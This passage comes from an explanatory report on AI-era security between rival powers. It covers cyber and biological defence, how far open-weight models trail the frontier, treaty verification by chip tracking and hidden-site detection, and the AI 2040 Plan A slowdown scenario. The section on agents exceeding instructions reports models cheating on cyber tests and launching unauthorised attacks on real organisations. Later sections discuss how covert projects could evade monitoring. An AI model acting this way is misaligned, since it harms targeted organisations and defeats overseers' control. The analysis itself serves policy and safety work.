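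These findings probably don't represent all software. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly repair flaws in their own products, so those flaws never appear in this record. Some of the findings may also be wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Somebody still has to check each report, so AI that finds flaws faster can leave volunteers with less time to repair the serious ones.

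Well-staffed projects are doing better. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, patched more than a thousand flaws in its core in October 2026, and large companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. Martin quotes these figures from the head of the NCSC in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). At the time, experts hadn't seen a matching rise in the number of flaws attackers were exploiting.

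Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, often with cheap models that anyone can download (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Ordinary precautions could have stopped many of these attacks, so the immediate problem is that organisations are slow to take them. Verizon's 2025 data breach report found that organisations had fully repaired only about 54% of the known flaws it tracked in devices at the edge of their networks, with a median repair time of 32 days.

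*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises a blog post in which David Chismon of the NCSC argues that AI will help attackers more for now, because they can give it more freedom. An AI system can easily tell whether an attack has worked, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. It is harder to tell whether a defence has worked, and a bad repair can shut down the company it was meant to protect. Chismon says a person therefore has to approve each risky step in a defence. The defenders' disadvantage should shrink if AI becomes more reliable. The NCSC is already building a system of AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks.

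All of this evidence concerns ordinary organisations, but peace between great powers depends more on a few exceptional ones, such as the forces that control nuclear weapons. These organisations have the resources to look for nearly every flaw, keep people on watch and disconnect their most important machines from the internet, so they might reach the stage that favours defence long before hospitals and small companies do. The best-guarded AI data centres might too, which would make deterrence by sabotage less credible.

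### Defending against biological attack

Biological defence is harder in one important respect, because nobody can immunise everyone overnight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity, and warns that AI may increase it. The size of any increase depends partly on whether AI can give untrained people practical laboratory skills.

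In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether AI models help novices with laboratory tasks that stood in for the practical side of misuse. Of the 153 participants, some could use AI models and the internet, while the others had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5%) and five in the internet-only group (about 7%) completed the main sequence of tasks.

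The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect from the models of mid-2025, but it doesn't rule out that they more than doubled a novice's chances.

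AI seems to help more with planning than with doing. AISI reported in late 2025 that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as people with only the internet to write a feasible plan for one difficult laboratory task. The gap between writing a plan and carrying it out gives real protection. However, models have improved a great deal since these studies, and laboratory trials take so long to run and publish that their results usually describe models no longer in use.

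Companies that make DNA to order can make an attack harder by screening customers and comparing each order with a list of dangerous sequences. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. The software's developers then improved it, and it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. In this case defenders found and repaired a weakness first, which is encouraging. But most countries still left screening voluntary in 2025, so a buyer with bad intentions needs to find only one supplier that doesn't screen.

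Early detection gives people more time to respond to an outbreak. If infections double every three days, raising the alarm 30 days sooner means raising it when there are about a thousandth as many cases. Several groups already sequence genetic material in sewage to look for unfamiliar pathogens as well as known ones. The main difficulties are collecting and analysing enough samples to notice an outbreak while it is small, and persuading governments to act on an uncertain warning.

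Air disinfection and protective equipment don't require anyone to identify the pathogen. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, Ewan Eadie and colleagues used lamps that emit far-UVC, ultraviolet light that penetrates skin much less than ordinary germicidal light. The lamps cut the level of live airborne microbes by about 98% within five minutes, even though the researchers kept releasing more. Researchers are still studying the lamps' long-term safety and the ozone they produce, and few buildings have them. Reusable respirators are simpler. A well-fitted one should keep out at least 90% of airborne particles, and at an assumed $30 each, a country could equip 50 million essential workers for $1.5 billion.

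Several imperfect defences can stop an outbreak together. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, disinfected air prevents half of these infections, and respirators prevent half of the rest. Each person then infects 0.75 others on average, and the outbreak shrinks. If each person would normally infect ten others, they would still infect 2.5 with the same measures, and the outbreak would grow. So these defences might stop many pandemics, but someone who could design a more infectious pathogen might overcome them.

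The biological evidence is therefore mixed, and much of it concerns defences that people have tested but not widely installed. These defences are especially useful in a multipolar world because rivals have little reason to object to them. A country that disinfects its air protects itself without threatening anyone, unless others suspect that it is preparing to survive an epidemic it plans to start.

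### How long defenders have

If only the developer can run a model, the developer can refuse dangerous requests, ban users who misuse the model and give defenders access first. These protections largely disappear once anyone can download a model of similar ability, because users can remove its safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. The time defenders have to prepare is therefore how long downloadable models take to match the best ones.

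AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured this lag for two downloadable Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. They performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. The downloadable models' safeguards did little to hinder AISI's testing. A long simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for the older Claude models that GLM-5.2 roughly matched.

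OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the lag stayed the same, a downloadable model would match it on cyber tasks between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its results don't show whether downloadable models will match the large jumps of 2026. AISI and its American counterpart later found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American models on cyber tasks.

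The downloadable models that AISI tested were Chinese and the best closed models were American, so its figures also roughly measure the gap between the two countries in this field. For AI in general, the research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023.

A lag of a few months matters more when progress is fast. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leading models can, and a model seven months behind can handle tasks about a third as long. Newer models have exceeded the trend. Faster progress would give defenders with the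 newest model a larger advantage over criminals, but also give the leading country a larger advantage over its rivals.

A short lag therefore makes a bid for dominance less likely to succeed and misuse harder to prevent. A lag of four to seven months gives a competent organisation time to install software patches, but probably not to replace old computer systems. The first Covid-19 vaccines were approved about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, and installing air-cleaning equipment in buildings would take years. Countries that want biological defences in time need to start before someone demonstrates a dangerous model.

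Developers could lengthen the lag for biology by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked well for downloadable models that predict or design proteins and had little effect on their other abilities, but that further training might undo it. Leaving the material out could delay a careless or unskilled user, but it would hardly slow a state with its own laboratories.

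### When AI agents exceed their instructions

Powerful AI can also cause harm when nobody intends an attack. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, according to Martin. Google said its Gemini model had breached three companies. In most of these cases, the models got in by basic means.

During a routine AISI test, AI agents took what AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra made similar unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. AISI also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests.

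Testers had asked many of the models to break into computers, and the models continued past the point where they should have stopped. This doesn't show that the models wanted power. Competition can't fully explain these incidents, since AISI has no product to rush to market and exists to make AI safer. If AISI can fail to contain an agent during a planned test, a military unit in a hurry is likely to find containment harder.

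An accident of this kind could be more dangerous between rival powers than its direct damage suggests. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese power station, the American government might truthfully call it an accident, but Chinese leaders would have little reason to believe it, since spies would give the same excuse.

More developers mean more chances for something to go wrong. If n developers each have an independent yearly chance p of a serious failure, the chance that at least one of them fails in a given year is:

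1 − (1 − p)^n

With an invented yearly risk of 2% for each developer, the numbers are:

| Developers | At least one serious failure in a year | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 18% |
| 3 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 87% |
| 30 | 45% | over 99% |

This argument for having very few developers treats every failure as equally bad. If the other developers contained nine failures out of ten, ten developers would together have about a 2% yearly chance of an uncontained failure, the same as a single developer whose failures nobody else could contain. But competition might raise each developer's risk above 2%, in which case the single developer would be safer.

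The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, and they probably aren't. Four companies had similar incidents within one summer. Such incidents may simply be common, or these four may have shared a cause, such as similar training methods or the same mistakes in isolating tests. Many companies also use the same chips and open-source software, so a single hidden flaw could affect all of them.

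Suppose half of each developer's 2% yearly risk of failure comes from a shared cause that would make all of them fail together. With ten developers, the yearly chance of at least one failure falls from 18% to about 10%. But the chance that all ten fail at once rises from practically zero to 1%, and no working AI would then be left to contain the failed ones. Shared causes weaken the simplest argument against having many developers, which is that each one adds another chance of failure. They also weaken one of the best arguments for having many, which is that working AIs could contain one that fails.

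Developers could reduce this danger by using different training methods and monitoring systems from one another. They could also publish reports of their incidents, as AISI did before changing the security of its own tests, so that others can avoid the same mistakes. Publishing would probably lower every developer's risk, though if they all adopted the same remedy, they would share any flaw in it.

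## Verification: what could be checked, and what states have agreed

A government is unlikely to limit its own AI for long if it can't tell whether its rivals are doing the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides verification into two parts. Inspectors have to confirm that the AI work a country declares is what it claims to be and follows the rules, and that the country is not doing other large-scale AI work in secret.

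Most proposals rely on tracking the hardware. Anyone can copy software in minutes, but training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, use a lot of power and come from very few factories. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, how large data centres use them, and whether any sites are hidden.

### Where the chips are

New chips are the easiest to follow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips, and only three companies make the fast memory they need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. If a factory refused to cooperate, the other powers could try to stop its production by cutting off its supply of equipment.

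Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think governments could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) says training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. A million chips would be enough for at least ten secret projects, although the missing chips probably have many different owners.

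Counts based on public records are especially likely to miss smuggled chips. Barnett adds that governments expecting a treaty might stockpile chips before it takes effect. A long public negotiation could therefore make the treaty harder to verify.

### What the data centres are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to learn what it is computing without learning how to copy its models, because companies and armed forces will not hand over their best models to a rival's inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes a way to do this.

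Hardware in the data centre would produce a short string of characters for each piece of code and data it used. The string works like a fingerprint. It doesn't reveal the contents, but it will no longer match if anyone changes them. The country would then send the encrypted originals to a neutral data centre built and guarded by both sides. Computers there would check the originals against the fingerprints, test whether the work had followed the rules, and release only the result.

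Inspectors would also need to know that the country had not left anything out of its declaration. They could repeat random parts of a declared training run on chips they trusted, and compare the site's power use with the power the declared work should need. These measurements are imprecise. If inspectors could measure a site's computing only to within 5%, a data centre with 100,000 chips could use 5,000 of them for something else without inspectors noticing.

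AI chips already contain some of the hardware needed for verification. Security features can restrict which software a chip runs, or let two parties process data that neither can read. But Baker and colleagues doubt that current versions would withstand a determined government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair flaws in the hardware itself, and replacing four million leading chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. China would also have little reason to trust features designed by an American company.

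Separate devices attached to the chips avoid some of these problems. They could read a sample of the data passing between chips, or measure power and heat. The devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so both sides could examine them closely. Harack and colleagues think companies might design, build and install them within months. Baker and colleagues are less optimistic, because accurate monitoring might need one device for every chip, and reading all the traffic between chips would mean redesigning some of the networking equipment. Installing millions of devices that a hostile government can't fool would probably take much longer than making one that works.

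"Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" are a more ambitious version of this idea. Each AI chip would share a tamper-resistant case with a small processor that could prove what the chip had done and restrict what it did next. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rivals could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each side could supply its own processor, and the chip would stop working if the two disagreed. Aarne and Petrie's illustrative figures for the added cost are 5% for a chip with one processor and 10% for a chip with two.

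Inspectors would still have to check that the factory was making the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie propose that they take apart a random sample, such as one device in every thousand. If a country had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one, and with 3,000 the chance would be 95%. Sampling protects well against a plot to train a huge model on compromised devices, but very little against theft, since a thief might need only one such device to copy a model.

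A processor that can restrict a chip can also help enforce an agreement. Under mutually assured compute destruction, each party could destroy or switch off the other's AI computers if the other cheated. This would be a strong deterrent, but a government might also use it to blackmail a rival that had complied. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of such a switch. That would make abuse less likely, but a cheater's allies could protect it by refusing approval.

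Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but could do so after about five years of serious effort. Funders have spent very little on the problem. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in 2024 grants for flexible guarantees. A five-year programme that started now would finish almost two years too late for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would begin in 2030.

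Governments could start verifying an agreement before all of this technology is ready. Inspectors could live at the data centres, as Koopmanschap and Barten suggest for the early stages. If the inspectors still weren't satisfied, the country could switch off its chips and let them confirm that the power was off. A complete shutdown is therefore much easier to verify than a deal that lets each side keep using its chips for approved work. It is also much more disruptive, because the country would lose the AI services its companies and hospitals had come to rely on.

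### Finding hidden sites

Satellites can find large data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which a computer program examined satellite images and found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts, but missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers use as a standard unit of AI computing power.

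| Size of site | Power | Cooling equipment | Chance of detection by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on such a small building | High, if nobody has disguised it |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Low |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Close to none |

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a government that was cheating would try to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding a site with 100,000 H100s would be difficult, though they can't rule it out.

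Electricity records have a similar weakness. Data centres use power steadily day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres are above 0.1 megawatts, so a test that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 100 to 300 false alarms. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors respond in stages, first asking for an explanation, then investigating more closely, and only later demanding a temporary shutdown. This would prevent some needless crises but also give a real cheat more time.

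Some people worry that a country could hide a data centre on the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that power and cooling would be manageable but repairs would be a serious problem. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have a fault about every half hour. Engineers couldn't easily reach the sealed capsules, so the owner would need a lot of spare equipment. Building the site would also require specialised ships that others could track. Teague and colleagues think a country that wanted to cheat would be more likely to build underground or inside a building that looked like an ordinary factory.

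People may be better than satellites at finding such places. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each of 300 people on a secret project had an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one did would be 95%. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, so governments could start them soon. But a government could choose loyal staff and watch them closely, and AI will reduce the number of people it needs. With 20 people and the same 1% chance for each, the chance of a leak would fall to 18%.

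Inspectors could also look for researchers instead of computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods for checking compliance with limits on AI research, including some for finding covert projects. Barnett notes that fairly few people can advance the most powerful AI, so others might notice if many of the best researchers suddenly stopped publishing or moved away. Watching researchers would become less useful as AI did more of the research.

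### When cheating pays

Verification doesn't have to catch every cheat. It only has to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose a country gains G if it cheats successfully, and that if others catch it, which happens with probability p, it gains nothing and pays a penalty L. Its expected return from cheating is (1 − p)G − pL, so cheating fails to pay when:

p > G / (G + L)

Stronger penalties can make up for weak inspections. If a secret AI project would be worth $50 billion to a country and sanctions would cost it $200 billion, inspectors need only a 20% chance of catching the project to deter it. If sanctions would cost only $50 billion, they need a 50% chance.

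The same calculation requires a much higher chance of detection if the prize is world dominance. If dominance is worth $5 trillion and the penalty is still $200 billion, inspectors need a 96% chance of catching the project. No penalty would matter once the project had succeeded, so they would need that chance of catching it while other states could still stop it. Sabotage would then be more useful than sanctions, because it could take away the prize.

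But a secret project might fail, or its developers might lose control of the AI. If leaders think it has only a 10% chance of giving them world dominance, its expected value is $500 billion and the chance of detection needed to deter them falls to 71%. So inspections don't have to be nearly perfect if governments are realistic about how hard it would be to take over the world.

Inspectors also become more likely to find a secret AI project the longer it runs, because it has to stay hidden every day, and a single careless employee or unusual electricity bill could expose it. If inspectors had a 10% chance of finding it each month, they would have a 47% chance of finding it within six months and a 92% chance within two years. Larger projects are easier to notice, so the most dangerous forms of cheating may be the hardest to hide.

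This "attacker's dilemma" gives several powers a reason to keep their promises even without a world government to punish violations. But it assumes that the other powers can see most of what a cheater is doing, survive any attack, and punish the cheater afterwards. A superintelligence might build undetected factories underground or in space and invent weapons that make retaliation impossible. The argument therefore applies much better to preventing superintelligence than to keeping the peace once one government has it. Human-level AIs might strengthen the argument if they understood this danger and helped their governments enforce the agreement.

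### How long verification would keep working

Better software would weaken an agreement that limits hardware, just as it would weaken deterrence by sabotage. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability has been falling by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table applies a range of rates to a dangerous model that needs 100,000 chips today. The lowest rate is an invented figure for a world that restricts AI research.

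| Yearly fall in the chips needed | Years until 10,000 are enough | Until 1,000 are enough | Until 100 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| By a factor of 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| By a factor of 1.2 | 13 | 25 | 38 |

At the rates Barnett cites, a ten-year agreement covering only hardware would probably fail before it expired. Governments would have to limit research as well, which is harder to check and would stop some useful work. Even with slow progress, inspections that worked for the first decade might be useless after forty years. People who wanted to deliberate for centuries would need much better inspections, or defences strong enough that a small secret project could no longer threaten everyone.

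Tracking new chips would slow this decline, because a cheat could not add to the hardware it had hidden at the start. But the hidden chips would become more useful over time. If the computing power needed for a given task fell by a factor of three each year, 10,000 hidden chips could do after two years what 90,000 could have done at the start.

*The Closing Window* describes how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sorts the possible causes by how easily governments could reverse them. They could replace a monitoring system that someone had learned to fool, or change their minds about admitting inspectors. It would be difficult to recover chips that had spread around the world. It would be almost impossible to make researchers forget a more efficient way to train AI, or to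 withdraw a dangerous model that thousands of people had downloaded.

A pause would be much easier to verify if it began before anyone had trained a dangerous model. Once trained, such a model would be a problem even if its developer never released it. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so inspectors would have to watch much smaller sites. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy, and the leading downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

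Barnett also lists a more multipolar world among the dangers. The United States and China might each bring their allies into an agreement today, but that would be harder if more countries developed advanced AI or stopped following either power. The number of inspections could grow quickly. Two powers that inspect each other need two sets, while nine that all insist on inspecting one another need 72. Smaller powers could avoid some of these inspections by relying on the United States and China to catch each other.

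Nobody can say exactly when the chance to restrain AI will disappear, so Barnett wants governments to prepare early by tracking chips and developing ways to monitor them. These measures would be useful even to people who don't yet want a pause. They could also give governments new ways to watch their citizens, which is a good reason to limit the measures to large data centres.

### A draft treaty

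MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty that shows how strict a durable agreement might need to be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The researchers think a 10% chance of human extinction would justify this, and many experts estimate the risk at around that level.

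The treaty would limit the total number of calculations that anyone could use to train a model:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Approval and monitoring required |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |

Some developers had already exceeded the upper limit by 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as many calculations as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models, but the coalition would restrict research that might lead to superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

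This limit of 16 chips is far below the roughly 10,000 that satellites can reliably detect. An H100 can perform roughly 4 × 10^14 useful calculations per second during training, so a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the treaty's upper limit on training compute in about a month. A permitted cluster of 16 would take about five years. The treaty would therefore depend heavily on chip records, spies and whistleblowers to find sites that satellites miss. Scher and colleagues expect to use all of these, along with short-notice inspections.

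They accept that the treaty would sacrifice some benefits of AI, give up the American lead, and create some risk of authoritarian control. They also say governments lack the political will to adopt it. But a weaker version might not last. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

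### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have begun to discuss AI, but they have not announced any limits that inspectors could check. Presidents Trump and Xi talked about AI regulation at a summit in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Their officials held a first dialogue on AI shortly before Xi visited Washington in September (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

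After that visit, the White House said the leaders had agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*). They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", and their "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mills (2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*) described the result more cautiously, as an agreement to keep talking and to discuss a way of reporting incidents. The summit produced no binding agreement on AI. Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump said he would leave regulation as it was.

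An incident channel could still prevent a war by letting one government explain an accident before the other responded. But each government would choose what to say, and the channel would give the other no way to check it.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should always remain under human control (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it. Inspectors can't enforce a limit on superintelligence without a definition. The two countries are also still competing over the hardware they would have to monitor together, and the United States tightened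 its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. It would also be one of the hardest promises to verify. Harack and colleagues expect governments to have only a limited ability to verify rules for AI weapons even after five years of work, because armed forces will not let rivals examine their systems closely.

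Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with verifying nuclear treaties. Inspectors could use radiation detectors to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. They have no comparable instrument for determining whether an officer seriously considered an AI's advice or simply approved it.

The two governments could at least use the dialogue to prepare for a more detailed agreement. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends using it to develop joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and ways to verify them. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. Officials could begin with modest steps, such as exchanging lists of large data centres and testing monitoring devices at one site in each country.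 These steps would show whether the two governments could let each other's inspectors in, though they would not rule out secret projects on either side.

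## A detailed scenario of a negotiated slowdown, and its critics

To protect a long deliberation, inspections and promises would have to keep working through elections, new inventions and attempts to cheat. The most detailed account of how they might is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 90-page scenario by Thomas Larsen and five co-authors that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes, year by year, how the United States and China could hold back superintelligence until 2040 without going to war. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation, not a prediction.

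The authors wrote the plan as a story to test it. According to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026), they think most AI policy proposals fall apart when somebody tries to write a detailed, plausible account of how one would succeed. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says they often found that an idea they liked contradicted another part of the plan, so they had to choose between the two.

A scenario like this can expose contradictions and give critics something definite to attack, but it can't show that events are likely to go the same way. A plan with twenty steps, each with an independent 90% chance of going right, has only a 12% chance of going right at every step. Séb Krier, a critic who works at an AI company, adds that scenarios mix descriptions, forecasts and wishes, and that the detail can make the mixture look more coherent than it is. The authors wish they had separated the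 three more clearly.

They also decided in advance that the American government would make good choices and that every other country would follow its own interests. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the scenario, explains this rule in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The scenario is therefore a better test of whether the deal could survive Chinese self-interest than of whether it could survive American politics. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that nobody can test a policy by assuming the political change it depends on.

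### How the deal would work

In the story, the American president proposes a deal in 2029. China accepts, partly because it is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. The measures in the first year are crude. Owners of large data centres and chip factories publish their big purchases and sales, and each country's inspectors visit the other's sites. All new training stops, but companies can keep running the models they already have. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI compute.

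Alexander gives a slightly different figure, saying the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. They would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the old ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them to registered data centres, or "whitesites", that both sides can inspect. Epoch AI, which had no power to demand records, had traced about 78% of frontier chips to their owners. According to *Additional research for Plan A*, if China began a year before the deal, it could probably hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States clear evidence.

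The figures in Hamamoto imply that the world would have about 280 million H100 equivalents at that point, so the hidden 1.5% would be about 4 million, enough for dozens of today's largest training runs. But in the scenario, the total grows to 60 billion by 2034, so the hidden chips would fall to less than 0.01% of the world's compute if their number didn't grow.

Research restarts in 2030 under new rules. Companies publish almost everything about how they train their models, but their customers' conversations stay private. This lets outsiders spot dangerous work and helps companies in other countries catch up. Both governments set the same ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, they stop raising the ceiling until about 2040.

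Under the ceiling, developers improve AI mainly by using more chips. Regulators hold back new algorithms because a government can switch off a data centre but can't erase an algorithm from people's memories. Hidden projects are also expected to copy published algorithms easily but have much more trouble getting chips.

Growth could upset the balance of power even if everyone obeyed the rules on AI. Alexander points out that if one of two equal economies grew by 150% a year and the other by 100%, after ten years the first would be about nine times the size of the second. The powers therefore confine the new robot industries to zones that all of them monitor. They also agree on shares of the world's compute and robots, with 35% for the United States, 20% for China and 45% for everyone else.

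Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to enforce the agreement. Each country builds its new data centres where its rival can reach them, with America's in Mongolia and China's in Canada. Each country's chips also need regular encrypted "continue" messages from the other. If one side cheats, the other can stop the messages or destroy the data centres. Both countries agree to this vulnerability, whereas under MAIM rivals threaten to sabotage each other without any such agreement.

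Kokotajlo explains why in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the deal collapsed after several years, the powers would race again with ten or a hundred times as much compute as before. In that case, he wants them to lose the data centres they have built since the deal, so that they return to roughly where they started. Because the data centres would be in third countries, he hopes either side could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war.

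### Why supporters want to finish within a decade or two

Supporters of Plan A want to end the slowdown within a decade or two because they doubt that rival governments can keep the deal going much longer.

Alexander worries most that agreements decay, noting that the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. Friedman reports that Plan A itself estimates about a 48% chance that the deal will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk stayed constant, it would be about 6% a year, and the deal would have a 27% chance of lasting twenty years intact, a 4% chance of lasting fifty, and about a 1 in 700 chance of lasting a century.

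A country could also break the deal by running a hidden AI project. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country using the 1.5% of chips it had concealed would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. In this scenario, it gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of staying undetected and progressing fast enough to win, and concludes that trying would not be worthwhile. A reader replied that China might cheat anyway, since signing the deal would slow the United States whether or not the secret project succeeded. Even a 5% chance of dominating the world might tempt some leaders.

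Inspections will also become less useful as better chips and algorithms make dangerous AI easier to build. Governments could slow this progress, but Alexander thinks stopping it might require authoritarian controls or a much poorer world. He also notes that people would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics while they waited. He thinks these dangers allow a somewhat longer delay than the other problems do, but still decades rather than centuries.

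These reasons become much weaker once people can trust AI to enforce the peace. In the scenario this happens in about 2040, when countries give their AIs the final say over weapons. Alexander writes that if the AIs then wanted until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, people should give them that time. So even Plan A's supporters expect a balance between human governments to last only for the first stage of a long deliberation, and the rest to depend on AI guardians.

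### What happens if the deal breaks down

Tom Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A but thinks it could make a breakdown of the agreement much more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the new data centres to flammable buildings put up while there is a fire outside the city. Under the plan, total compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast, so the explosion would be about 25 times as fast with the compute available in 2033 and about 600 times as fast with that available in 2040.

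| When the deal breaks down | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of an intelligence explosion | Time for one that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Same | Same | A year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | About 600 times | Less than a day |

The result is sensitive to the fivefold estimate. If each tenfold increase in compute only doubled the speed, the same explosion would take about three months in 2033 and three weeks in 2040. But Davidson's figures leave out the further speedup from algorithms that regulators had banned. Researchers would have published many of these by then, and a cheat could start using all of them at once.

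If a rival could get superintelligence within a week, a government that suspected it of trying would be tempted to start building it first, even if nobody had cheated yet. As other countries caught up, there would be more rivals to suspect. How much Plan A adds to the total danger depends on what would have happened without it. Someone who thinks an immediate race is 99% likely to kill everyone will not worry much about making a later one faster. But if a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, Plan A might create the danger it was meant to control.

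Davidson accepts that destroying the new data centres would solve most of this problem, but he has three doubts about whether it would happen. The first is that a few days' delay in detection might be too long. A cheat could use millions of AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring system, and could copy its best models elsewhere before it lost its computers.

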